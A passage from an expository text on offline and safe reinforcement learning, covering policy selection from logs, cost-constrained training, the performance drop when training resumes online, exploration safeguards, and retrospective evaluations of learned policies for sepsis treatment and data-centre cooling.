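More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. On one hopping dataset, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies, because one good episode can make them look best. The machine's high setting can mislead in the same way. If medium always gives 0.6, a single trial of each will favour high 80% of the time. Ten trials of high would reveal the danger 89% of the time, but would break the machine twice on average.

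### Choosing settings from the log alone

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared ways of choosing a policy without running any. One method uses the log to fit a new Q-function for each policy, then picks the policy with the highest estimated value. Another picks the policy whose Q-values come closest to satisfying the Bellman equation. A third, action difference, picks the policy whose actions are closest to the logged ones.

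No selection method was best throughout, and choosing at random was sometimes as good as any of them, especially when the developer could run only a few policies afterwards. Action difference did reasonably well in many of the industrial and energy tasks. It tends to select policies that resemble the existing one, so it should avoid sudden drops in performance but will also miss large improvements.

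The first method can repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. A Q-function fitted to the machine's log would assign a value of 0.9 to always choosing high, so the method would select that policy. Action difference would select medium, which is closer on average to the logged settings. But like TD3+BC's imitation term, it measures how far a policy's actions are from the logged ones, not how dangerous they are.

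### A separate limit on harm

Most of these methods estimate an average return, in which a high reward can make up for an occasional injury. Constrained offline learning keeps the two apart. Each step has a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, and the policy must keep the expected total cost below a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le \kappa$$

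Suppose a machine setting injures someone once in 1,000 uses on average, and the limit is an average of 0.01 injuries per 100 uses. This setting averages 0.1 injuries per 100 uses, so the limit excludes it no matter how much it earns, although the limit still restricts only the average number of injuries.

A common approach subtracts $\lambda$ times the excess cost from the reward and raises $\lambda$ whenever the estimated cost is over the limit. The estimated cost comes from a second Q-function, which has the same extrapolation error as the Q-function for reward. For cost, though, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, so a cautious method raises its cost estimates for actions with little data.

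*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual test for such methods. It has over 75,000 episodes from 38 simulated tasks, including driving, with a cost recorded at each step. The data came from agents trained in the simulators under different cost limits, so the logs include both cautious and reckless behaviour. The test ranks compliance with the limit above reward. A policy's cost score is its total cost divided by the limit, so any score above 1 is a violation. Developers can also make the logs harder to learn from, for example by relabelling some high-cost episodes as safe and rewarding.

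Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, report that their method consistently met the cost limits on this benchmark without separate settings for each task. The method trains a generative model to imitate the logged behaviour and penalizes the new policy for departing from that behaviour. When the change that would raise reward conflicts with the change that would lower cost, the method removes the conflicting part of each before updating the policy.

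They also prove a bound on the policy's cost. If the KL divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy is at most $\varepsilon$ in both directions, then

$$V_c^{\pi} \le V_c^{\pi_b} + \frac{(c_{\max} + \gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V_c$ is the expected discounted cost, $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ measures how much more a behaviour-policy action can cost than the new policy's own choice. Guo and colleagues read this as a guarantee that the policy is at least as safe as the logged behaviour, but the bound is too loose for that. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, $c_{\max}$ at 1, $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ at 0, it allows an extra cost of about 1,400, when the largest possible total is 100. The evidence that the method is safe therefore comes from running its policies in simulators.

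### Logs with and without accidents

A constrained method has to learn from the log which actions are unsafe. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use logs with both safe and unsafe episodes. Their method first learns to imitate the logged actions with the lowest expected safety cost, then looks for high rewards among similar actions. They report better safety and higher rewards than earlier methods, including in simulated driving. But the method needs records of dangerous behaviour, and outside a simulator, somebody must have been exposed to that danger.

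Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, take the opposite approach and exclude unsafe states from training. The data come either from a controller designed to stay within a safe region or from a log without its unsafe steps. With discrete actions, the learned policy is the behaviour policy adjusted towards higher Q-values:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

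They report safer behaviour than existing methods, with similar or better performance. But they acknowledge that an agent trained this way has no direct evidence of what separates safe actions from unsafe ones, and that the version trained on a log can't strictly guarantee safety in use.

The machine's log contains no breakdowns, so an operator who removed all unsafe records would remove nothing. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives the high setting 23% of the choices, the same as IQL with $\beta = 10$.

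An operator can't tell from an accident-free log where accidents begin, and recording accidents means exposing someone to the risk. If a setting injures someone once in 1,000 uses, a log of 100 uses will show no injury about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that even one setting's injury rate is below one in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 uses without an injury. If the true rate is one in 1,000, 3,000 uses would injure three people on average.

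Records of ordinary work sometimes include accidents, and learning from these causes no new harm. Such records help most with accidents that are common under current practice and least with those that only a new policy would cause. Simulated accidents hurt nobody, but they show where danger begins only if the simulator is accurate. Designers can also specify where danger begins themselves, and some offline methods have relied on this more than their name suggests. Jackson and colleagues note that earlier model-based methods, including MOPO, used the test environment's rule for when an episode ends, which for the hopping robot defines when it has fallen. Jackson and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but they call the assumption unrealistic.

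### Staying where the data are

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent can sometimes learn to avoid accidents from a log that doesn't show how bad they are. They trained about 16,000 agents on simulated tasks, many with rewards that had been set to zero, drawn at random or reversed. With reversed rewards, a hopping robot lost reward for moving forward without falling. Even with these wrong rewards, ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, often learned to hop better than the behaviour policy, and its robots stayed upright for longer.

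The explanation is pessimism combined with how the researchers collected the data. An episode of hopping ends when the robot falls, so the log has no record of what happens afterwards. Pessimism therefore makes the agent avoid falling even when every reward is zero. Li and colleagues show that a pessimistic algorithm in effect solves a constrained problem that penalises leaving the data, and they call the resulting behaviour a survival instinct. The agent takes the rest of the episode into account, whereas behaviour cloning may copy a familiar action that leads to a fall a few steps later.

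Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with enough data will, with high probability, visit only safe states if the log covers only safe states and some policy can stay among them. The original data can include unsafe behavior, because a developer can remove those records before training. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting every step with a cost from the data for a set of safety tasks and training two pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialized methods and generally had low costs, except on tasks that involve moving in a circle. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

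This partly answers the dilemma. The agent doesn't need to learn how bad an accident is, but someone still has to identify the unsafe records. Deleting them also doesn't undo any harm done during collection. The machine's high setting would remain in the data because its only record is a good one, though a strong enough penalty for scarce data could still rule it out.

The effect also depends on what Li and colleagues call positive data bias, the tendency for policies that stay within the data to be good ones. In the hopping logs, longer episodes usually had higher returns. In logs from a running robot that never falls, every episode had 1,000 steps, and in most cases agents with wrong rewards at best roughly matched the logged behaviour. Varied logs also weakened the effect, because they offer many ways to stay within the data, including bad ones. The algorithm mattered too. CQL failed almost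 completely with wrong rewards on the walking robot, and both CQL and IQL often kept robots upright no longer than the behaviour policy did.

Li and colleagues recommend routinely training on wrong rewards as a check, because a method that scores well without the true reward may be getting its benchmark results from the data. They also warn that when the bias conflicts with the developer's intentions, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. Suppose a hospital's records end when patients recover and go home, while patients who stay ill have long records. Unless the developer marks each discharge as a success, a pessimistic agent could treat recovery as an unknown outcome and prefer treatments that keep patients in hospital.

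## What happens when training resumes online

A developer who has trained a policy on a log, and checked it as well as the log allows, may still want a better one. The obvious next step is to let the agent keep learning from its own actions, in what is called an offline-to-online pipeline. In simulators, performance often falls sharply at first and takes thousands of steps to recover, even though the agent starts with a competent policy. An agent that did this in a hospital or a factory would make its worst decisions soon after taking control.

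### How an agent abandons a good action

Pessimism protects the agent during offline training, but it is also one cause of the drop. CQL's penalties add up over the steps of a task. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, an average penalty of 0.036 per step lowers an action's estimated value by 3.6 over a long task, so an action with a true value of 0.6 would have an estimate of −3. This does no harm offline, because the agent only compares estimates to choose the best action, and pessimism gives poorly known actions even lower estimates.

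The trouble starts when the agent begins to collect real results:

1. The agent tries an action that the log does not contain. Its estimate was −6, but it brings a return of 0.1.
2. The agent raises its estimate for this action to 0.1.
3. The new action now looks better than the good one, because 0.1 is higher than −3. The policy switches to it and loses 0.5 every time.
4. The agent rarely takes the good action any more, so it gets few results that could correct the −3.

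The agent's estimate for the new action is accurate, but it chooses wrongly because its estimate for the good action is far too low. If it takes a random action 10% of the time and has four to choose from, it will return to the good action about once in 40 decisions. One trial would correct the estimate in a table of values, but a neural network changes its estimates gradually and may need many trials.

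Q-value estimates can also deteriorate when the agent stops training on the logged data. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the Bellman error on logged data while agents learned only from new data. In one example, where the offline policy was much worse than the logged behaviour, the error passed 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps and the Q-values diverged. In another, where the offline policy was better, the error peaked near 100 and the Q-values did not diverge.

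Offline training can leave an agent worse off than no training. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent trained offline with TD3+BC to an untrained agent that had the same log in its buffer. Both then learned online, and the untrained agent did better from the beginning. Shin and colleagues attribute such results to inaccurate value estimates from offline training.

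### Correcting the values before exploring

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), introduced in 2023, limits how far CQL can push a value down. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, describe it as a small change to CQL's penalty, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, which the algorithm can estimate from the returns in the log. Once an estimate falls below $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$, lowering it further does not reduce the penalty, so the penalty stops pushing it down. If the reference policy is worth 0.5 in the example above, the good action's estimate stays near 0.5 or higher instead of falling to −3, so a new action that returns 0.1 no longer looks better.

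Calibration has a drawback, which the machine with three settings illustrates. The reference value is the average logged reward, 0.554. The table gives the values that CQL and Cal-QL converge to with $\alpha = 0.05$, assuming both spread the penalty over actions in proportion to $\exp(Q)$.

| Setting | True average reward | CQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
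| High | −1.28 | −0.09 | 0.55 |

Medium has the highest value under both methods, but CQL puts the dangerous high setting 0.7 below it, while Cal-QL puts high only 0.06 below. A small error in the values, or one more use of high that happened to go well, would be enough to make an agent trained with Cal-QL switch to high. The reference value keeps the agent from settling for mediocre actions, but it also removes much of the margin that kept the agent away from dangerous ones.

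Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL) corrects the values with new data instead. It begins with a warm-up in which the offline policy acts without changing, for 5,000 steps in the experiments of Li, Ni and colleagues. The agent then discards the log and continues with a standard online algorithm, updating its values many times per step. In the earlier example, the warm-up would produce many records of the good action returning 0.6, and training on these would raise the action's estimated value well above 0.1 before the agent tried anything new.

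The warm-up is in effect a short deployment of the offline policy. It carries that policy's existing risks but adds no exploration. But it corrects only the values of actions the policy takes. The agent gets no new data about other actions before it begins to try them without a pessimistic penalty.

Shin and colleagues also start by collecting data with the frozen policy, but they use the data to train a second value function alongside the old one. The second function learns from both the log and the new data, and the policy then follows a weighted average of the two functions. On nine walking and running datasets, this method reached a total score of 939 after fine-tuning, compared with 752 for ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly half of the gain came from a log of random walking, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.1 and the new method scored 88.

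### How long the drop lasts

Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, tested online fine-tuning after offline training on the agents' own logs. An agent first learned online from scratch, for a million steps in one version of the experiment. The researchers then used IQL to train a policy on the agent's complete log, and this policy continued learning online for 450,000 steps. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds in each of 12 simulated environments and scaled scores so that an agent trained only online scored 100.

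On the hopping robot, IQL's score fell from 108 to 103 over the 450,000 steps. When Su and colleagues extended fine-tuning to a million steps, the score dropped sharply early on, then recovered, and the final policy was better than the offline one. A developer whose budget ran out before the recovery would have been left with a worse policy than the offline one. IQL's score fell in ten of the 12 environments. Cal-QL improved its policies in half of the cases, but often from a poor start, because its offline training had worked badly on these logs. In one kitchen task, its score fell from 115 to 41.

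*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model-based study, found faster recoveries. Its method trains a pool of policies offline, each weighing predicted reward against uncertainty differently. An algorithm then chooses which policy acts in each state, and only that policy learns from the result. The paper analyses the early drop in 24 runs, with three seeds in each of eight settings. Half the settings kept the original task, and the other half changed the gravity, friction, noise and rewards.

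The median run needed 12,000 steps to return to its starting score. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps, and every run recovered within 38,000. The hopping robot generally took longer than the running one. The method with the better final scores had the larger average drop on the unchanged tasks in this analysis, at 7.9 points compared with 3.4 for Cal-QL. Its average final score across all the unchanged tasks was 89, compared with 66 for Cal-QL.

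The same paper compares the most optimistic and most pessimistic policies in a pool, each fine-tuned separately. On unchanged tasks, the pessimistic policies averaged 86 and the optimistic ones 57. On changed tasks, the optimistic policies did better, averaging 68 against 34. This is a concern for safety because a changed environment is a common reason to resume learning, and caution learned from the old log seems to help least there.

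### Keeping the policy or keeping the log

Some fine-tuning methods keep the agent close to the offline policy, for example with a warm-up or a pessimistic penalty, while others keep training on the logged data. Li, Ni and colleagues propose choosing between these approaches by comparing the offline policy's return with the average return of the logged episodes. If the policy's return is higher, the agent should stay close to the policy, and if it is lower, the agent should keep training on the logged data. If the two are about equal, the choice should matter little.

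The test of the rule covered 63 settings, each pairing one of 21 datasets with one of three offline training methods, and used ten seeds per setting. In each setting, it compared the best method that relied on the policy with the best one that relied on the log.

| | Policy better than log | About equal | Policy worse than log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the policy worked better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
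| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Relying on the log worked better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 settings and pointed to the wrong side in three. Always relying on the policy would have been right in 27. The rule is therefore useful, although it did poorly when the policy and the log were about equal.

The rule is harder to apply outside a simulator. A developer can calculate the log's average return from the data, but also needs the average return of the offline policy, which the researchers measured by running the policy. When they used learned Q-values instead, the rule was right only 51% of the time and recommended the wrong side 30% of the time. A developer would need either a reliable off-policy estimate of the policy's return or some trial runs of the policy.

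The method that gives the best final performance can be bad for safety. When the offline policy was better than the log, a pessimistic penalty kept the early drop in performance smallest, but a warm-up led to better results in 27 of 32 settings. When the policy was worse than the log, resetting the network to random values first was the better way to use the log in 13 of 23 settings. A reset agent can learn from the log, but it begins by acting at random, which offline training was supposed to prevent.

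### Holding the policy in place for a while

Cho and colleagues looked for a method that avoids the early collapse without giving up later improvement. They used six simulated tasks: two mazes for a four-legged robot, two kitchen tasks for a robot arm, and two tasks for a robotic hand. Each agent learned online for 400,000 steps without access to the log. The researchers measured the early drop as the starting success rate minus the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

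Cho and colleagues first tested existing remedies. Removing the log from CQL's online training often caused a sharp drop in performance, while keeping CQL's penalty tended to lower the final success rate. Longer warm-ups and more frequent value updates did not reliably prevent the collapse. Adjusting Cal-QL's penalty helped in the mazes but not consistently elsewhere. They also penalized changes in the Q-values directly. This slowed the changes, but the policy still collapsed.

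Their own method, ANCHOR, acts on the policy as well. It penalizes the KL divergence between the current policy and the offline one, with a weight $\beta$ that falls steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps. The ideal policy under this penalty has the same form as in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. It multiplies the offline policy's probability of each action by $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the offline policy takes the good action 98% of the time and the new action 2% of the time, and their estimated values are again −3 and 0.1. The ideal policy then takes the new action 31% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, and 91% when $\beta$ is 0.5. The penalty gives the agent time to correct the estimate of −3, but if it is still wrong when $\beta$ gets small, the policy will switch to the new action anyway.

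ANCHOR greatly reduced the early collapse, and after 400,000 steps its average success rate was 96%, compared with 84% for WSRL and 69% for Cal-QL. ANCHOR helps only if the offline policy is worth preserving. On a task where the offline policy almost never succeeded, neither ANCHOR nor the other methods improved it.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation. If the policy stays close to the offline one, it visits similar states, so Q-values that were accurate before should remain fairly accurate. They assume that a small change in the policy changes the states it visits by a proportionally small amount. This excludes cases in which one unusual action in a rare state changes everything that follows. Many accidents happen this way, so the theory has little bearing on them.

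### A score is not a count of accidents

All of these experiments measure lost reward or failed tasks, but the same loss can involve very different amounts of harm. For example, two policies for the machine could both average 0.1 per use. One always chooses a new, slow setting that earns 0.1 and never breaks anything. The other chooses medium 73% of the time and high 27% of the time, and breaks the machine about once in 19 uses. A learning curve would show the same drop from 0.6 for both.

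The benchmark tasks have the same limitation. In the kitchen tasks, the arm earns reward for each appliance it operates correctly, so an arm that stands still and an arm that breaks the kettle both earn no reward. A recovery time of 12,000 steps also does not show what happened during those steps. If a hopping robot fell every 200 steps, it would fall 60 times before it recovered.

The learning curves leave out some of the exploration. In the model-based study, every policy in the pool is first run once on the new task, and the best five are kept. With 100 policies and up to 500 steps for each, this can add 50,000 steps to the 100,000 that count as fine-tuning. Ranking the policies from the log alone lowered the average final score only from 82 to 78, a drop that would be worth accepting in most settings where accidents matter.

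ANCHOR's results also depend on trial runs, because Cho and colleagues chose its settings for each task from 18 combinations. They acknowledge that they did not test ANCHOR under strict safety constraints, and the model-based study suggests safeguards for practical use, such as keeping the offline policy as a fallback.

### Budgets and recovery policies

One way to limit the damage is to restrict exploration. *Mind the Gap* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) requires the agent to do at least as well in every episode as a conservative policy, apart from a fixed exploration budget. The algorithm estimates the conservative policy from all the data so far. It normally chooses actions that could plausibly be the best, but it overrides this choice whenever the budget might run out.

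Suppose an episode has ten uses of the machine, the conservative policy always chooses medium, and the budget is 0.5. Choosing slow instead of medium uses 0.5 of the budget, so the agent can try it once per episode. Twenty trials would take 20 episodes, instead of the two needed if the agent chose slow every time. For longer tasks, the algorithm explores during different parts of different episodes and joins these parts into the equivalent of one fully exploratory episode.

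Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the environment, the average shortfall from the best policy still shrinks towards zero, and that the safety requirement increases the total shortfall only by a constant factor. The budget spreads losses out, which helps when many small losses are easier to bear than one large one. But because the budget is measured in reward, it limits injuries only to the extent that the reward function penalizes them. It also applies to each episode separately, so a budget of 0.5 allows a total loss of 500 over 1,000 episodes.

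In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead try to prevent specific accidents that a person has to put right, such as broken glass or an object knocked out of reach. They trained a real robot arm on three tasks: pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, pushing an object past moving obstacles, and playing soccer within a boundary.

Before online learning starts, their method trains three components from demonstrations. A task policy learns from successful attempts, and a recovery policy learns from examples of how to avoid or escape from dangerous situations. A predictive model learns from both successful attempts and failures. During online learning, the model simulates the next $H$ steps of the task policy and estimates the risk as

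$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\; P(\text{failure at step } i)$$

If the risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. For example, suppose the model predicts failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the current step and the next two, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9. The risk is 0.01 + 0.045 + 0.162, or about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.1 the recovery policy would choose the action.

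Li, Lei and colleagues report that this reduced failures requiring human intervention by 73.1% on average in real-robot training, while performance rose by 11.3%. This is better evidence about harm than a simulator score because the failures happened on a physical machine. Risk remains, since a robot that would otherwise have had 100 such failures would still have about 27.

Like the method of Koirala and colleagues, this one needs records of failures, which moves some of the harm to data collection. That does little damage when the failure is a ball leaving a table, but nobody could stage failed treatments on patients. The model and the recovery policy stay fixed during online learning, because there are too few failures to train the recovery policy further. Predictions of danger may therefore become less reliable as the task policy improves and reaches situations missing from the demonstrations.

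### How much exploration a log can save

*Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studies how much a good starting policy can reduce the data an agent needs. The learner has a reference policy, whose single-policy concentrability $C^*$ measures how well it covers the best policy. The learner may run the reference policy, explore in other ways, or combine the two. The task has $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, and the learner must get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return.

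The simplest approach is to run only the reference policy and then train offline on the results. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Xie, Jiang and colleagues show that this takes at most $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. They also prove that in the worst case, every method needs at least about

$$\frac{H^3 S \min\{C^*, A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, even if it explores. Suppose a hospital has ten possible treatments at each step. If $C^*$ is 2, both figures contain a factor of 2, so exploration can't substantially reduce the number of patients needed in the worst case. The hospital can learn about as quickly by continuing its usual practice and training on the records, and it needs about a fifth as many patients as an agent that explores from scratch.

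If $C^*$ is 50, usual practice rarely includes the best treatments. Training on its records may take 50 units of data where exploration from scratch takes ten, and in the worst case the reference policy doesn't help exploration at all. The hospital would have to choose between observing many patients under its usual practice and testing unfamiliar treatments on fewer patients. Xie, Jiang and colleagues also show that a combined method can beat both approaches when the reference policy covers the best policy only for the first part of the task.

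The theorem is about the number of episodes rather than injuries, but it helps distinguish cases where the pipeline reduces total exploration risk from those where it mostly delays it. When the log covers a good policy, the agent can find that policy offline and has little need to try anything new. Even a drop in performance may then be less harmful than learning from scratch. In the model-based study, the lowest average scores during fine-tuning were between 11 and 47, while an agent learning from scratch starts at about 0.

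When improvement depends on untried actions, offline training can't reduce the number of trials needed to find out whether they are safe. If a new treatment harms one patient in 1,000, that harm is just as hard to detect after offline training as before it. Offline training can still help by giving the agent a competent starting policy and a record of which familiar actions are bad, so it doesn't have to rediscover them. But the first trials of unfamiliar actions come later, often when the system is already in use and people have begun to rely on it.

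The early drop adds risk, but developers can partly avoid it by keeping the policy fixed while it is in use, retraining it offline on the new records, and checking each new version before replacing the old one. Some researchers already design algorithms to need as few replacements as possible. The policy would improve more slowly and still learn little about actions it never takes, but one misleading comparison could not make it suddenly stop choosing a good treatment.

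## Use in hospitals, industrial plants, robots and recommendation

Evidence from real systems comes from retrospective studies, which use old records to estimate what a policy would have achieved, and live trials, which let the policy act and measure the result. In medicine, most of the evidence is retrospective. The best-documented live use of offline reinforcement learning is in cooling a data centre, whose operator gave the policy control of a few machines at a time.

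### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give patients fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, add drugs called vasopressors to raise it. They still disagree about the right balance between the two. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London introduced the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of both. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes it as a proof of concept.

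*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. The developers split each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, sorted the blocks into 750 states and had the system suggest doses of fluid and vasopressor for each state. Training added no risk for the patients because it used records of treatment they had already received.

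The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, survival got worse the more patients' actual doses differed from the recommended ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took such results to suggest that AI-based dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes.

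The data do not support such a strong conclusion, because doctors may agree with the system more often in easy cases. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients are routine cases with a 10% risk of death, and doctors give the recommended dose to 80% of them. The other 300 are difficult cases with a 50% risk, and doctors give the recommended dose to only 30%. Even if the dose has no effect, 16% of the patients who received the recommended dose will die, compared with 34% of the rest.

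Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, wrote that reinforcement learning for sepsis still faced "a severe evaluation challenge". In a later experiment, doctors saw the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. Such an experiment can measure how advice changes prescriptions, but not whether patients do better.

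### When the sickest patients get the drug

The same problem, which statisticians call confounding, can make a good drug look harmful. In the example below, a drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points for every patient, but doctors give it mainly to severely ill patients.

| | Patients given the drug | Deaths | Patients not given it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
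| Mild cases | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| All patients | 450 | 205 (46%) | 550 | 150 (27%) |

If the log does not record severity, the learner can learn only from the last row, so it learns to give nobody the drug. Under that policy, 400 of the 1,000 patients would die, compared with 355 under the doctors' existing practice and 300 if everyone got the drug.

The safeguards from earlier sections do not detect this mistake. Pessimism lowers the estimated value of actions with few records, but here both choices have hundreds. Importance sampling would estimate the death rate without the drug at 27%, when the true rate is 40%, so the policy would pass evaluation.

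If the log records severity, the learner can compare patients of the same severity and see that the drug helps. But real records usually capture severity only in part. A doctor may notice that a patient looks worse than the test results suggest and prescribe accordingly, and no algorithm can adjust for that observation if it isn't recorded.

Newer algorithms have not removed this difficulty. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to recognize combinations of patient state and treatment that are missing from the log, and limits how often the policy can reach them. The paper reports a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with doctors' decisions. But this estimate was calculated from the same Boston database, and keeping the policy within the logged data does not correct for confounding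 in that data.

### When to start vasopressin

The most careful recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), trained a policy on data from 3,608 patients in five California hospitals. Every hour, the policy decides whether to start vasopressin, a drug that doctors may add when the usual vasopressor, norepinephrine, is not enough. Its reward combines survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood marker of shock.

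The researchers then applied the policy to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the policy's, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

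Doctors gave vasopressin mainly to sicker patients, as in the example above, so much depends on the adjustment. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and death to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio $R$ above 1, the formula is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. An odds ratio of 0.81 gives about 0.9, so $R$ is 1/0.9, or 1.11, and $E$ is 1.46. Some unrecorded advantage could account for the finding if doctors were 1.46 times as likely to follow the policy for patients who had it, and patients without it were 1.46 times as likely to die. The same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval gives about 1.27. Both numbers are modest, given that the records did not include the source of the infection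 or when doctors brought it under control.

The researchers also looked for effects that should not exist, such as a link between following the policy and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered block of time. None was statistically significant. But the odds ratio for the odd-even comparison was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, which is too wide to rule out a bias as large as the reported benefit.

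In other checks, the link with mortality was no longer significant when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, used two-hour blocks or weighted the parts of the reward equally. The records also contain few examples of the recommended timing. Of the 2,362 patients for whom both the policy and the doctors chose vasopressin, only 338 received it in the hour the policy recommended.

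Randomized trials of vasopressin suggest a smaller benefit than the policy's apparent one. *ABC'S of AI* cites a combined estimate of a 5% lower risk of death, with an interval from 13% lower to 4% higher, and advises caution because of this difference. However, *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* reports that one large trial found fewer deaths among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% compared with 35.7%. Earlier treatment might therefore help even if the retrospective study overstates the benefit.

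Kalimouttou and colleagues say the policy needs randomized trials before doctors use it at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team plans to introduce the policy in real clinical settings before expanding nationally.

A trial under way in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho bears on the same question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how each hospital alternates between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reaches 0.4. Doctors can depart from the assigned strategy for any patient, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the hospital's schedule determines the strategy, sicker patients are not more likely to be assigned the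 earlier start. The trial could show whether starting early saves lives, but it does not test the learned policy, which weighs many features of each patient.

Reinforcement learning has been used with patients in settings where mistakes are less dangerous. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the REINFORCE trial, which used it to personalize messages about taking medication. An unhelpful message is much easier to correct than a wrong dose in intensive care.

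### Cooling a data centre

Computer servers overheat without constant cooling, so an operator can't let an untrained agent experiment with the fans. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives this as the reason for training in a simulator, which can also reproduce conditions that the company's sensors have not yet recorded. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that accurate simulators of server rooms are too hard to build, and they trained their policy only on logs.

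The logs came from two rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing website. They covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, with a record every five minutes. Conventional controllers ran the rooms throughout, adjusting each cooling unit according to nearby sensors. Collecting the data therefore added no risk, but the logs covered only a narrow range of behaviour.

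The policy sets the fan speed and the cold-water valve of every cooling unit it controls. Its reward is

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big)$$

where $f_m$ and $o_m$ are the fan speed and valve opening of unit $m$, $T_n$ is the air temperature at sensor $n$ on the cool side of the servers, $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$, and $\rho_T$ and $\rho_L$ are temperature limits. The constant $r_0$ keeps the reward positive, and the $\beta$ terms are weights. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower saves about 27% of its energy. The policy mostly saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the valves slightly.

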